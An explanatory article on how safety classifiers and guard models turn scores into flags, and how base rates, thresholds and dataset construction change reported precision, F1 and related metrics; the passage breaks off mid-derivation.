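# How Base Rates and Decision Thresholds Change Safety Classifier Results Across Datasets

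## How a safety classifier turns a score into a decision

A safety classifier is a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to check what users type and what the chatbot answers, and then block, log or review whatever the classifier flags. Most classifiers give each item a numerical score and flag it if the score passes a cutoff, called the decision threshold.

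Researchers test a classifier on a dataset of labelled examples and publish figures such as precision or F1. These figures depend on the threshold and the dataset as well as the classifier. The dataset matters because the share of harmful items ranges from one percent or less in some samples of real traffic to 100 percent in some test sets. Following a single item from text to score to flag, and then counting the flags, shows where each factor affects the figures.

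### Where the classifiers sit

A guard model is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to classify text as safe or harmful. The guard usually reads the user's prompt before the chatbot does, and the system may block the request or show a warning if the guard classifies it as unsafe (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026, *TWGuard*). A guard can also check the chatbot's reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats prompt classification and response classification as separate tasks because users generally ask for information and chatbots generally provide it. Its guard, which Meta built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, performs both tasks, with only the wording of its instructions changed between them.

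A moderation API is a classifier that a company hosts and outside developers query over the internet. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes one that returns an overall flag, a flag for each of 13 categories of harm, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the API flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. If both categories share a threshold, it lies between 0.38 and 0.86, but the guide does not give it. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, and warns that these policies may need adjusting as it upgrades the model. After an upgrade, a developer's existing threshold may flag different content.

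An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the chatbot's activations, the internal numbers the chatbot computes as it processes text, so it doesn't need a second language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the whole prompt, and converts the average into a number between 0 and 1. The system then compares that number with a threshold. Probes add little cost because the chatbot has already done nearly all the computation, whereas checking every conversation with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of the service.

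Probes can also run while the chatbot is still writing. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that runs a probe either as a step in generation, where it can stop a reply before the next token, or in parallel with generation, where it adds no delay.

Many systems run a classifier that needs little compute before one that needs much more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score. They trusted the probe when the score was very low or very high and sent the uncertain items in between, about 8% of the total, to a full language model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar approach in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content and a slower model that reasons about the written policy reviews it. Because the second classifier receives traffic that the first has already filtered, the share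 of harmful items will usually be much larger there than in the chatbot's overall traffic.

### From token probabilities to a score

Language models write text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Llama Guard is instructed to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its answer, and each word is a single token in its vocabulary. Inan and colleagues could therefore use the probability of the first token as the score.

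Some of the probability goes to tokens that are neither word, so evaluators commonly rescale the two that matter until they sum to one. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, use this method for guards that answer "safe" or "unsafe", "yes" or "no", and "harmful" or "unharmful". If *a* is the log-probability of "unsafe" and *b* the log-probability of "safe", then

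score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a log-probability of −1.2 and "safe" one of −0.4. Their probabilities are 0.30 and 0.67, with 0.03 left for all other tokens, and the score is 0.30 / 0.97, or 0.31. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^a gives 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), so the score depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities.

A guard that writes the more probable of the two words will write "unsafe" exactly when *a* is larger than *b*, meaning the score is above 0.5. An operator who reads only the word is therefore using a threshold of 0.5, even if nobody chose it. With a threshold of 0.9, "unsafe" would have to be more than nine times as probable as "safe".

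IBM's *Granite Guardian* family of guards (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of this method. It adds up the probabilities of all tokens containing "yes" among the 20 most likely first tokens, does the same for "no", and rescales the two sums to total 1. The label, however, comes from the single token the guard outputs, so the label and the score can disagree in close cases. For example, if "No" has probability 0.45, "Yes" 0.40 and a lower-case "yes" 0.12, the guard outputs "No" even though its harm score is 0.54.

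Developers can set a threshold other than 0.5. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that refuses Bangla prompts scoring 0.43 or higher. Operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts can use a second setting of 0.35. If a prompt scores below the refusal threshold but its classification is uncertain, it goes to a separate "review" outcome. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard with separate thresholds for user queries and replies.

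The effect of changing the threshold depends on how the scores are distributed. Liu and colleagues tested several guards on one set of prompts and found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, so their scores were mostly near 0 or 1. With scores like these, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 may change very few verdicts, and an operator may have to try 0.99 or 0.01 to get a noticeably different result. The guards were also overconfident, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of such items are harmful.

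Guards that score a reply token by token need a rule for combining the scores into one verdict, and that rule can have more than one threshold. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) flags a reply if one token scores very high or if two tokens in a row pass a lower threshold. *HaloGuard 2.0* rejects using a single threshold for every token because isolated spikes would trigger it. It also rejects rules that require a long run of high scores because they can never catch a short harmful answer.

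### Guards that return only a label

Some guards return no score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's policy as input, generates reasoning about the content, and returns a conclusion. Mozilla.ai notes on its page *gpt-oss-safeguard* that its software library for running guards leaves the score field empty for this model because the model returns a discrete verdict. Kramár and colleagues likewise set no threshold for the prompted language models they compared with their probes.

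Other systems return grades. Microsoft grades content as safe, low, medium or high severity in each of four categories of harm, and the default text filter for models in its catalogue blocks anything graded medium or above. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe". Operators can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), so they have only two threshold settings to choose from.

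Some metrics cannot be computed when a classifier gives no probability. Inan and colleagues wanted to compare Llama Guard with GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure API, but neither GPT-4 nor Azure gave a probability, so they could not use the metric they used for everything else. Azure at the time returned a whole number from 0 to 6 for each category, so they tried each cutoff from 1 to 6 and kept the one that did best on each dataset. This favored Azure, because an operator facing new traffic has no labels for choosing a cutoff that way.

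### Counting the flags

Once a threshold is set, every item in a labelled dataset falls into one of four cells. In an invented test set of 1,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and a guard flags 125.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

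This is a confusion table, and all the common metrics come from it.

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | Share of all items that are truly harmful | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | The dataset alone |
| True-positive rate (TPR), or recall | Share of harmful items that the guard flags | 80 / 100 = 80% | Harmful items only |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless items that the guard flags | 45 / 900 = 5% | Harmless items only |
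| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly harmful | 80 / 125 = 64% | Both classes |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71 | Both classes |

TPR and FPR are within-class metrics, meaning each uses only one row of the confusion table. Deleting all 900 harmless prompts would leave the TPR at 80%. Precision uses the "flagged" column, which holds items from both rows, so its value depends on how many harmful and harmless items the dataset includes. F1 has the same dependence because it is calculated partly from precision. Its formula, 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 45 + 20), puts false positives from one class and false negatives from the other into the same denominator. Accuracy also mixes the classes, and it is a poor guide when harm is rare. The guard in the table is right on 93.5% of the prompts, but a guard that flagged nothing would be right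 on 90%.

Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of harmful and harmless items flagged, so TPR and FPR each fall or stay the same. Changing the threshold to improve one therefore risks worsening the other. The TPR and FPR at a given threshold are the classifier's operating point. For example, Padhi and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter guard has a TPR of 0.68 at an FPR of about 0.1 on their pooled test data.

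Two other metrics cover all thresholds, so they require a score. AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUPRC, or average precision, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is calculated from counts of both harmful and harmless items, so AUPRC, like precision, depends on the proportion of each in the dataset.

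An operator cannot tell from either area how a classifier will perform at the threshold in use. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each category of its moderation model, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but does not give the TPR or FPR of the model's flags.

### Which numbers should carry over?

Padhi and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter guard on several public datasets. Its F1 is 0.874 on AegisSafetyTest, where 233 of 359 prompts are harmful, but 0.649 on ToxicChat, a collection of real queries to an online chatbot, where 362 of the 2,853 prompts they used are harmful. F1 is lower on ToxicChat although the guard and the rule for flagging are the same in both tests, and AUROC is slightly higher, at 0.940 compared with 0.924 on AegisSafetyTest.

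The guard's F1 is much lower on real users' queries than on the other dataset, but its AUROC is at least as high, meaning it separates harmful from harmless queries at least as well. The datasets differ in their base rates (65% versus 13%), in the kinds of prompts they contain, and in how annotators labelled them. These four figures aren't enough to determine how much of the drop in F1 comes from each difference.

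A within-class rate is calculated from one class alone, so a change in the proportion of harmful items does not by itself change it. The rate should hold on a new dataset if the new harmful items receive scores like those of the old harmful items, and the new harmless items receive scores like those of the old harmless ones. The confusion table cannot show whether the scores are similar in this way.

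## How common harmful content is in user logs and in test sets

Researchers build most test sets to check whether a classifier catches harm, and harmful prompts are more useful for this than ordinary ones. These sets therefore tend to have much higher base rates of harmful content than samples of what people send to chatbots or post online. A few test sets, however, contain only harmless prompts.

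### Base rates in published data

Three public collections contain real conversations with chatbots. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains a sample of the first messages that users sent to an online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. Four researchers labelled the messages, except those that an automatic filter scored as clearly harmless. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains another million, from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their chats. Classifiers, mainly OpenAI's moderation API, labelled the two larger collections.

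Companies that run chatbots publish less about how common harmful content is. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports how often two kinds of harm appeared in prompts from OpenAI's users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users and messages show signs of a mental health crisis. Outside chatbots, annotators for *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) labeled 240,000 random tweets from a single day in 2022.

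Most of the test-set counts below come from Padhi and colleagues, who listed the harmful and harmless items in each public dataset they used. Some sets, such as OR-Bench and the safe half of XSTest, contain only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. Evaluators use these sets to measure over-flagging. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) used OR-Bench as a control when testing detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules).

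| Data | Unit | Base rate | Origin of the items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, signs of psychosis or mania | Message | 0.01% | User traffic | OpenAI |
| OpenAI prompts, hateful threats | Prompt | 0.017% | User traffic | Markov and colleagues |
| OpenAI prompts, self-harm | Prompt | 0.04% | User traffic | Markov and colleagues |
| ChatGPT, signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Message | 0.05% | User traffic | OpenAI |
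| Twitter, hate speech | Tweet | 0.7% | Random sample of one day | Tonneau and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | User message | 3.08% | Random subset of a log | Zhao and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversation | 5.4% (54,427 of 1,000,000) | Log | Zheng and colleagues |
| WildChat | User message | 6.05% | Log | Zhao and colleagues |
| ToxicChat, all items | First user message | 7.10% | Random sample of a log | Lin and colleagues |
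| OR-Bench control set | Prompt | 0% | Harmless by design | Tehabsim and colleagues |
| XSTest, safe half | Prompt | 0% | Harmless by design | Padhi and colleagues |
| ToxicChat, test subset | First user message | 12.7% (362 of 2,853) | Log, minus items the filter cleared | Padhi and colleagues |
| OpenAI Moderation test set | Text sample | 31.1% (522 of 1,680) | Web text and model-written text | Padhi and colleagues |
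| SafeRLHF | Response | 50% (1,000 of 2,000) | Safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts | Padhi and colleagues |
| BeaverTails | Response | 57.4% (1,733 of 3,021) | Replies to red-team prompts | Padhi and colleagues |
| AegisSafetyTest | Prompt | 64.9% (233 of 359) | Prompts from a harmlessness dataset | Padhi and colleagues |
| HarmBench | Prompt | 100% (239 of 239) | Harmful by design | Padhi and colleagues |
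| SimpleSafetyTests | Prompt | 100% (100 of 100) | Hand-written harmful prompts | Padhi and colleagues |

The rows cover different kinds of harm, so some of the difference between 0.01% and 7% comes from how much each label includes. The smallest figures are for single categories. The labels in the chat logs cover several categories at once, and most of the flagged content is sexual. In WildChat, sexual content makes up 88.5% of the user messages that the moderation API flagged. OpenAI's mental health figures also count people in distress, who may not have broken any rule, but that base rate still applies to a classifier that has to find their messages.

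### How the method of collection sets the rate

Random sampling gives an estimate of how common harmful content is in the source, but when harm is rare, annotators must label many items to find a few harmful ones. Tonneau and colleagues drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, and three annotators labelled every tweet. In the Kenyan sample, 0.2% were hateful, which is about 40 tweets. If a classifier caught half of those 40, its measured TPR of 50% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

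A random sample also represents only the people in its source. Zhao and colleagues ran the same moderation API on several datasets and found that it flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, often with adversarial or explicit prompts. Within that dataset, Zheng and colleagues found flagged user messages in 22.8% of conversations with the chatbot Vicuna-33B, compared with 2.3% of those with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

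Researchers who cannot afford to label thousands of harmless items often enrich the sample by searching for harmful items before labelling. The oldest method is to label only posts that contain words from a list. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, note that fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful, compared with 31% in one earlier dataset that restricted which tweets were included. A single user had written 96% of the racist tweets in that dataset. Word lists also miss hateful posts that use none of the listed words, so a TPR measured on the resulting dataset does not cover those posts.

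Rahman and colleagues instead used classifiers to select tweets for annotation. They trained five kinds of model on five existing datasets, scored a large random collection of tweets, and kept every tweet that any model scored above a cutoff. Annotators labelled a random sample of these and judged 14.1% hateful. A lower cutoff would have included more non-hateful tweets and probably reduced that figure, so the dataset's base rate depends partly on the cutoff its makers chose.

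Markov and colleagues trained their moderation model on three streams of user data: random items, items with high scores, and items with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. This captured up to 22 times as many undesired items as random sampling. Padhi and colleagues also oversampled likely harmful content when choosing chatbot replies for human annotation. Their model classified 409 of 11,000 replies (3.7%) as unsafe, but they sent annotators a batch of 400 replies it had classified as unsafe and 600 it had classified as safe.

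Selecting test items by score changes a classifier's FPR as well as the base rate, compared with the original traffic. The 600 "safe" replies were hard for the model to classify, so a similar classifier would make more mistakes on them than on 600 random harmless replies. The effect is strongest when researchers select one classifier's errors. Zheng and colleagues built a small benchmark from toxic messages that OpenAI's moderation API had missed. This selection put the API at a disadvantage, and an updated version scored an F1 of 0.36, about half of GPT-4's 0.71.

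Red-teaming produces the highest rates of harmful content. Red-teamers write prompts intended to draw harmful behavior out of a chatbot, so they determine what share of the prompts is harmful. A set with no harmless items, such as SimpleSafetyTests, can measure TPR but not FPR, and precision on it is always 100% if the classifier flags anything. Harmless-only sets can measure only FPR.

When the items are chatbot replies, the base rate also depends on which chatbot wrote them. The replies in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and a more cautious chatbot would have given fewer harmful answers to the same prompts. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, users sent flagged messages at similar rates to Vicuna-13B (3.2% of conversations) and Llama-2-13B-chat (2.8%), but flagged replies appeared in 2.7% of the Vicuna conversations and only 0.18% of the Llama ones.

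Some datasets are balanced on purpose. For SafeRLHF, Padhi and colleagues kept prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe reply, which fixes the base rate at 50%. Developers who generate test data with a language model can also choose the base rate, because they decide how many harmful and harmless items to request.

### Several rates from one dataset

The table lists ToxicChat at both 7.10% and 12.7%. The first is the share of toxic messages among all 10,166 items. The second is the share in the test half after Padhi and colleagues removed every item that no human had labelled. The test half should hold about 5,083 items, so they removed roughly 2,230 that the filter had scored as harmless. Dividing their 362 harmful items by 5,083 gives 7.1%, so the removal accounts for nearly all of the difference.

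Evaluating a classifier only on the human-labelled items can inflate its FPR. A guard that wrongly flags 100 messages has an FPR of 4.0% on the 2,491 harmless items in that subset, but 2.1% if the other 2,230 harmless items are included and it flags none of them. Lin and colleagues, who also evaluated classifiers only on the subset, expected the omission to have little or no effect on judging a model's overall quality. That is reasonable for precision and recall, which stay the same if the classifier would have flagged none of the omitted items, but not for FPR.

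The base rate also depends on what counts as harmful. Lin and colleagues labeled jailbreaks separately and found them in 1.75% of messages. They regarded jailbreaks as a special kind of toxic message, so excluding them from a toxicity test could bring the base rate as low as 5.35%. Padhi and colleagues counted an item as harmful if it had either the toxicity or the jailbreak label. Tehabsim and colleagues used only harmless ToxicChat messages, as examples of ordinary traffic, so their base rate was zero.

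The base rate in *HATEDAY* would be very different for a hate speech classifier than for an offensive language classifier. Offensive tweets that were not hateful outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and by 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

### When a classifier supplies the labels

Nobody has read all of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so its published rate is really the share that a classifier flagged. That share includes the harmful items the classifier caught and the harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

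flagged share = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

The guard in the earlier confusion table had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. On a log where 1% of messages are harmful, it would flag 5.75% of messages (0.8% true positives plus 4.95% false positives), nearly six times the true rate. On a log with no harmful messages, it would still flag 5%. The overestimate is worst for the rarest categories. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, even an FPR of 0.1% makes the flagged share at least ten times the true rate. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures rare conversations can significantly change its mental health figures.

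Missed messages can matter as much as false positives. When Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation API on ToxicChat, it caught 11.7% of the toxic messages with a precision of 84.3%, so it flagged about one message for every seven that the annotators considered toxic. The annotators and OpenAI may have defined harm differently, so some misses may not have been errors under OpenAI's policy. Still, LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the same website as ToxicChat and has labels from the same API, and Zheng and colleagues expected it to contain more harmful content than the API had flagged.

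Zhao and colleagues checked WildChat with two tools. The moderation API flagged 6.05% of user messages, and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, flagged 8.12%. Only 3.73% of messages were flagged by both tools, and 10.46% were flagged by at least one. The researchers reviewed messages that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them toxic, which means each tool had missed many. They had set Detoxify's threshold at 0.1 after initial experiments, so the measured base rate also depends on a decision threshold.

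Using the same classifier throughout rules out differences between detectors, but that classifier may make more errors on one chatbot's style of writing than on another's. This possibility weakens the argument in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* that comparisons between chatbots in LMSYS-Chat-1M are sound because one classifier labelled all of them.

*ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot platforms, reports mean toxicity scores from 0.0088 for Perplexity to 0.0407 for Claude. A mean of 0.04 could come from 4% of messages scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0, or from every message scoring 0.04. The mean equals the share of toxic messages only if the scores don't overstate or understate toxicity on average.

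### Messages, conversations and users

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that 0.07% of the users active in a given week do. For signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot, the figures are 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. The rate per user is higher because one qualifying message is enough to count a person, and most people send several messages a week. Counting over a month instead would usually raise it further. (OpenAI's figures for suicide, 0.05% of messages and 0.15% of users, are harder to compare because the message count includes implicit signs and the user count does not.)

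A few heavy users can make a jailbreak prompt's share of turns larger than its share of users. In WildChat, 211 users sent the most common jailbreak prompt 3,903 times. They are 0.10% of the dataset's roughly 205,000 users, whom Zhao and colleagues identified by IP address, while the prompt accounts for 0.15% of the 2.6 million turns if each appearance is one turn.

The share of conversations with harmful content depends on how harmful messages cluster. In a sample of 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zhao and colleagues found flags on 3.08% of user messages and 4.12% of chatbot replies. If flags fell independently, 7.1% of conversations with a single message and reply would contain at least one flag, and the share would be higher for longer conversations. Zheng and colleagues found flags in only 5.4% of conversations. The sample was small, but the gap suggests that harmful messages and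 harmful replies tend to occur together.

The most useful base rate is measured in the unit the operator acts on, such as the share of messages that are harmful for a filter that blocks single messages, or the share of users who send harmful content for a team that reviews accounts. Some harm does not fit naturally into a per-message rate. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages, and that an annotator would not necessarily label any one of them as harmful by itself.

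### Pooled test sets

Evaluators often combine test sets to get one overall figure. Padhi and colleagues pooled all ten sets in their list, in which 4,641 of 11,347 items are harmful, a base rate of 41%. That rate follows from the sizes of the sets, not from any chatbot's traffic, and leaving out BeaverTails alone would lower it to 35%.

The pool also combines prompts with replies, and its labels do not all mean the same thing. In two of its three sets of XSTest replies, "harmful" means that the chatbot complied with the request and "benign" means that it refused. In the larger of these two sets, 271 of the 449 replies are labeled harmful. In the third set, where the label records actual harm, only 78 of the 446 replies are. Many of the 271 are therefore probably harmless answers that a good guard should not flag.

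Pooling also affects TPR and FPR, even though each is calculated from only one class. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF supply 59% of the pool's harmful items, so the pooled TPR mostly reflects how well a guard recognizes harmful replies in those two sets. ToxicChat supplies 37% of the harmless items but only 8% of the harmful ones, so how a guard treats real users' queries affects the pooled FPR heavily and the pooled TPR very little.

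## Why precision and F1 change when only the base rate changes

When a guard moves from a test set to live traffic with far less harmful content, its precision and F1 will change even if it scores each kind of prompt as before. The simplest case is a pure prevalence shift, in which the base rate changes but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. At a fixed threshold, TPR and FPR then also stay the same, so we can use them to calculate precision and F1 at any base rate.

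### The two formulas

Suppose a share π of N items is harmful. The guard flags TPR × πN harmful items and FPR × (1 − π)N harmless ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula from Bayes' theorem. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, uses this formula under the name Precision@π.

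F1 also depends on the harmful items that the guard misses, which make up a share π(1 − TPR) of the total. Putting true positives, false positives and misses into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives

F1 = 2π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR + π)

The denominator is the share of items the guard flags plus the share that are harmful.

The table applies the formulas to two invented guards and to a program that flags every item it receives. Guard A has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, so it catches nearly all harmful items but also flags one harmless item in ten. Guard B flags fewer items of both kinds, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.01.

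| Base rate | Precision, A | Precision, B | F1, A | F1, B | F1, flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 7% | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 0.7% | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Guard A's F1 falls from 0.93 on a balanced test set to 0.12 in the 0.7% row, although its error rate on each class is the same in both. Tonneau and colleagues found hate speech in 0.7% of random tweets, and ToxicChat as a whole has a base rate of about 7%.

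Precision and F1 fall with the base rate because a guard has fewer harmful messages to catch and more harmless ones to flag wrongly. Among 100,000 messages at a base rate of 50%, guard A correctly flags 47,500 and wrongly flags 5,000. At 0.7%, only 700 messages are harmful. Guard A catches 665 of them but wrongly flags 9,930 of the 99,300 harmless messages. At the same base rate, guard B catches 560 harmful messages and wrongly flags 993 harmless ones.

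### How selective a flag must be when harm is rare

Dividing the true positives by the false positives gives the odds that a flag is right:

odds that a flag is right = (TPR / FPR) × π / (1 − π)

The first factor, TPR/FPR, is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the guard is to flag a harmful item than a harmless one. It does not change when only the base rate changes. The second factor is the base rate written as odds. Guard A has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and guard B has one of 80. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of harm are 1 to 99, so the odds that a flag is right are 9.5 to 99 for guard A (a precision of 9%) and 80 to 99 for guard B (45%). At this base rate, a guard needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half its flags to be right.

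Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, states the general rule while assessing tools that predict which defendants will commit violence before trial. To reach a precision of α, a classifier needs

TPR / FPR ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π

At a base rate of 10%, a guard needs a TPR-to-FPR ratio of 9 to reach 50% precision and 81 to reach 90%. At a base rate of 1%, it needs ratios of 99 and 891. Because TPR cannot exceed 1, these ratios also limit the FPR. At a 1% base rate, even a guard that catches every harmful item needs an FPR of about 1% or less for 50% precision and about 0.11% or less for 90%.

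Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores in any way that keeps items in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold unchanged. For example, if an operator squares every score and lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, the guard flags exactly the same items. Better probability calibration can therefore make the scores easier to interpret without making the flags more precise. Moving the threshold to a different point in the ordering can change the ratio, but it also changes the TPR.

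At a 1% base rate, a detector's precision exceeds 0.5 only if its likelihood ratio (TPR divided by FPR) exceeds 99. Some detectors achieve this. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, estimates that at this base rate one detector used alone would have a precision of 0.57, while an ensemble of several would have 0.13. These precisions correspond to likelihood ratios of about 129 and 15. The ensemble's precision is lower because its FPR is 9.4 times that of the single detector.

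*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day, with two break-ins that each affect ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and had an FPR of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering the TPR to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, whereas raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 instead would reduce it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the FPR limits what such a system can do more than the TPR does.

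The network and its two daily break-ins are assumptions, but a base rate that low is plausible for chatbots. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in 0.017% of prompts from OpenAI's users, and at that rate about one in 75 of guard B's flags would be right. Axelsson also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm. The evidence came from studies of operators in power stations and factories, since nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

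The precision an operator needs depends on what happens to flagged messages. Blocking a user's message is hard to defend when the flag is probably wrong, but sending it to a slower and better classifier may have little downside. In such a cascade, the precision of the first classifier is the base rate for the second. If guard B screened traffic with a 0.7% base rate, 36% of the messages it flagged would be harmful. The harmless ones would probably be harder to classify than average, since guard B had already misclassified them.

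### The score for flagging everything

A program that flags every item has a TPR and an FPR of 1. Its precision is simply the base rate, and its F1 is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A classifier that flags every message has an F1 of 0.23 on the human-labelled half of ToxicChat, where 12.7% of messages are harmful. Its F1 rises to 0.79 on AegisSafetyTest, where 65% are harmful, and to 1.0 on a dataset containing only attacks.

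A classifier with no information about the items gets its highest expected F1 by flagging all of them. If it flags a random share q of items, its TPR and FPR both equal q, and its F1 is 2πq / (π + q), where π is the base rate. This value rises as q rises. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that flagging everything maximizes expected F1 for any classifier that gives every item the same score, however rare the positive class is.

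On some benchmarks, always answering "unsafe" gets a higher F1 than real models do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so this baseline scores 0.690. Five real models score between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini labels 97% of the safe records as safe but scores only 0.702, because it misses many of the unsafe ones. These figures imply a TPR of about 0.56. If 5% of records were unsafe, a model with the same TPR and FPR would score about 0.5, and the baseline would score less than 0.1.

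Padhi and colleagues' Granite guard has an F1 of 0.874 on AegisSafetyTest, which is 0.09 above the baseline of flagging everything. Its F1 on ToxicChat is lower, at 0.649, but exceeds the baseline there by much more, 0.42.

Similar F1 scores on two datasets can likewise hide different error rates. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the larger model an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation test set and 79.3% on ToxicChat, without stating either base rate. In the versions that Padhi and colleagues used, the base rates were 31.1% and 12.7%. A guard with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.09 would have an F1 of 83% at the first rate and 69% at the second. If the model had roughly that operating point on the moderation set, it must have done better on ToxicChat to reach 79.3%. The two F1 scores alone are not enough to determine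 whether it did, because many combinations of TPR and FPR give the same F1.

### When every item is harmful

With π = 1, the false-positive term vanishes from the F1 formula and leaves

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

where R is recall. This is recall on a stretched scale: a guard that misses half of the attacks scores 0.67, and one that misses a fifth scores 0.89. Guard A beats guard B on such a set, 0.97 to 0.89, and flagging everything beats both.

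*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) deals with this by reporting only recall for its attack-only sets. Other evaluations include F1 on attack sets in an average. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports average F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 for two input guards over seven prompt benchmarks, including SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. In the versions that Padhi and colleagues used, those two contain only attacks, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on both. *RePolicy* (2026), which evaluates safeguards for AI agents, averages F1 over six benchmarks with equal weight, regardless of their size or share of unsafe items.

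Equal weights keep a large benchmark from dominating the average, but they make the ranking of guards depend on which benchmarks are chosen. Suppose an evaluator averages F1 over one attack set, one balanced set and one set with a 7% base rate, and guard B scores 0.87 to guard A's 0.83. Adding two more attack sets raises guard A's average to 0.89 and guard B's to 0.88, so guard A now leads. Each guard has the same recall on the added sets as on the first attack set, so the evaluator has learned nothing new about either one.

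### Where two guards change places

In the earlier table, guard A has the higher F1 at a base rate of 50% and guard B at 7%. To find where they cross, set the two F1 formulas equal and multiply out. The terms containing both TPRs cancel, and what remains is

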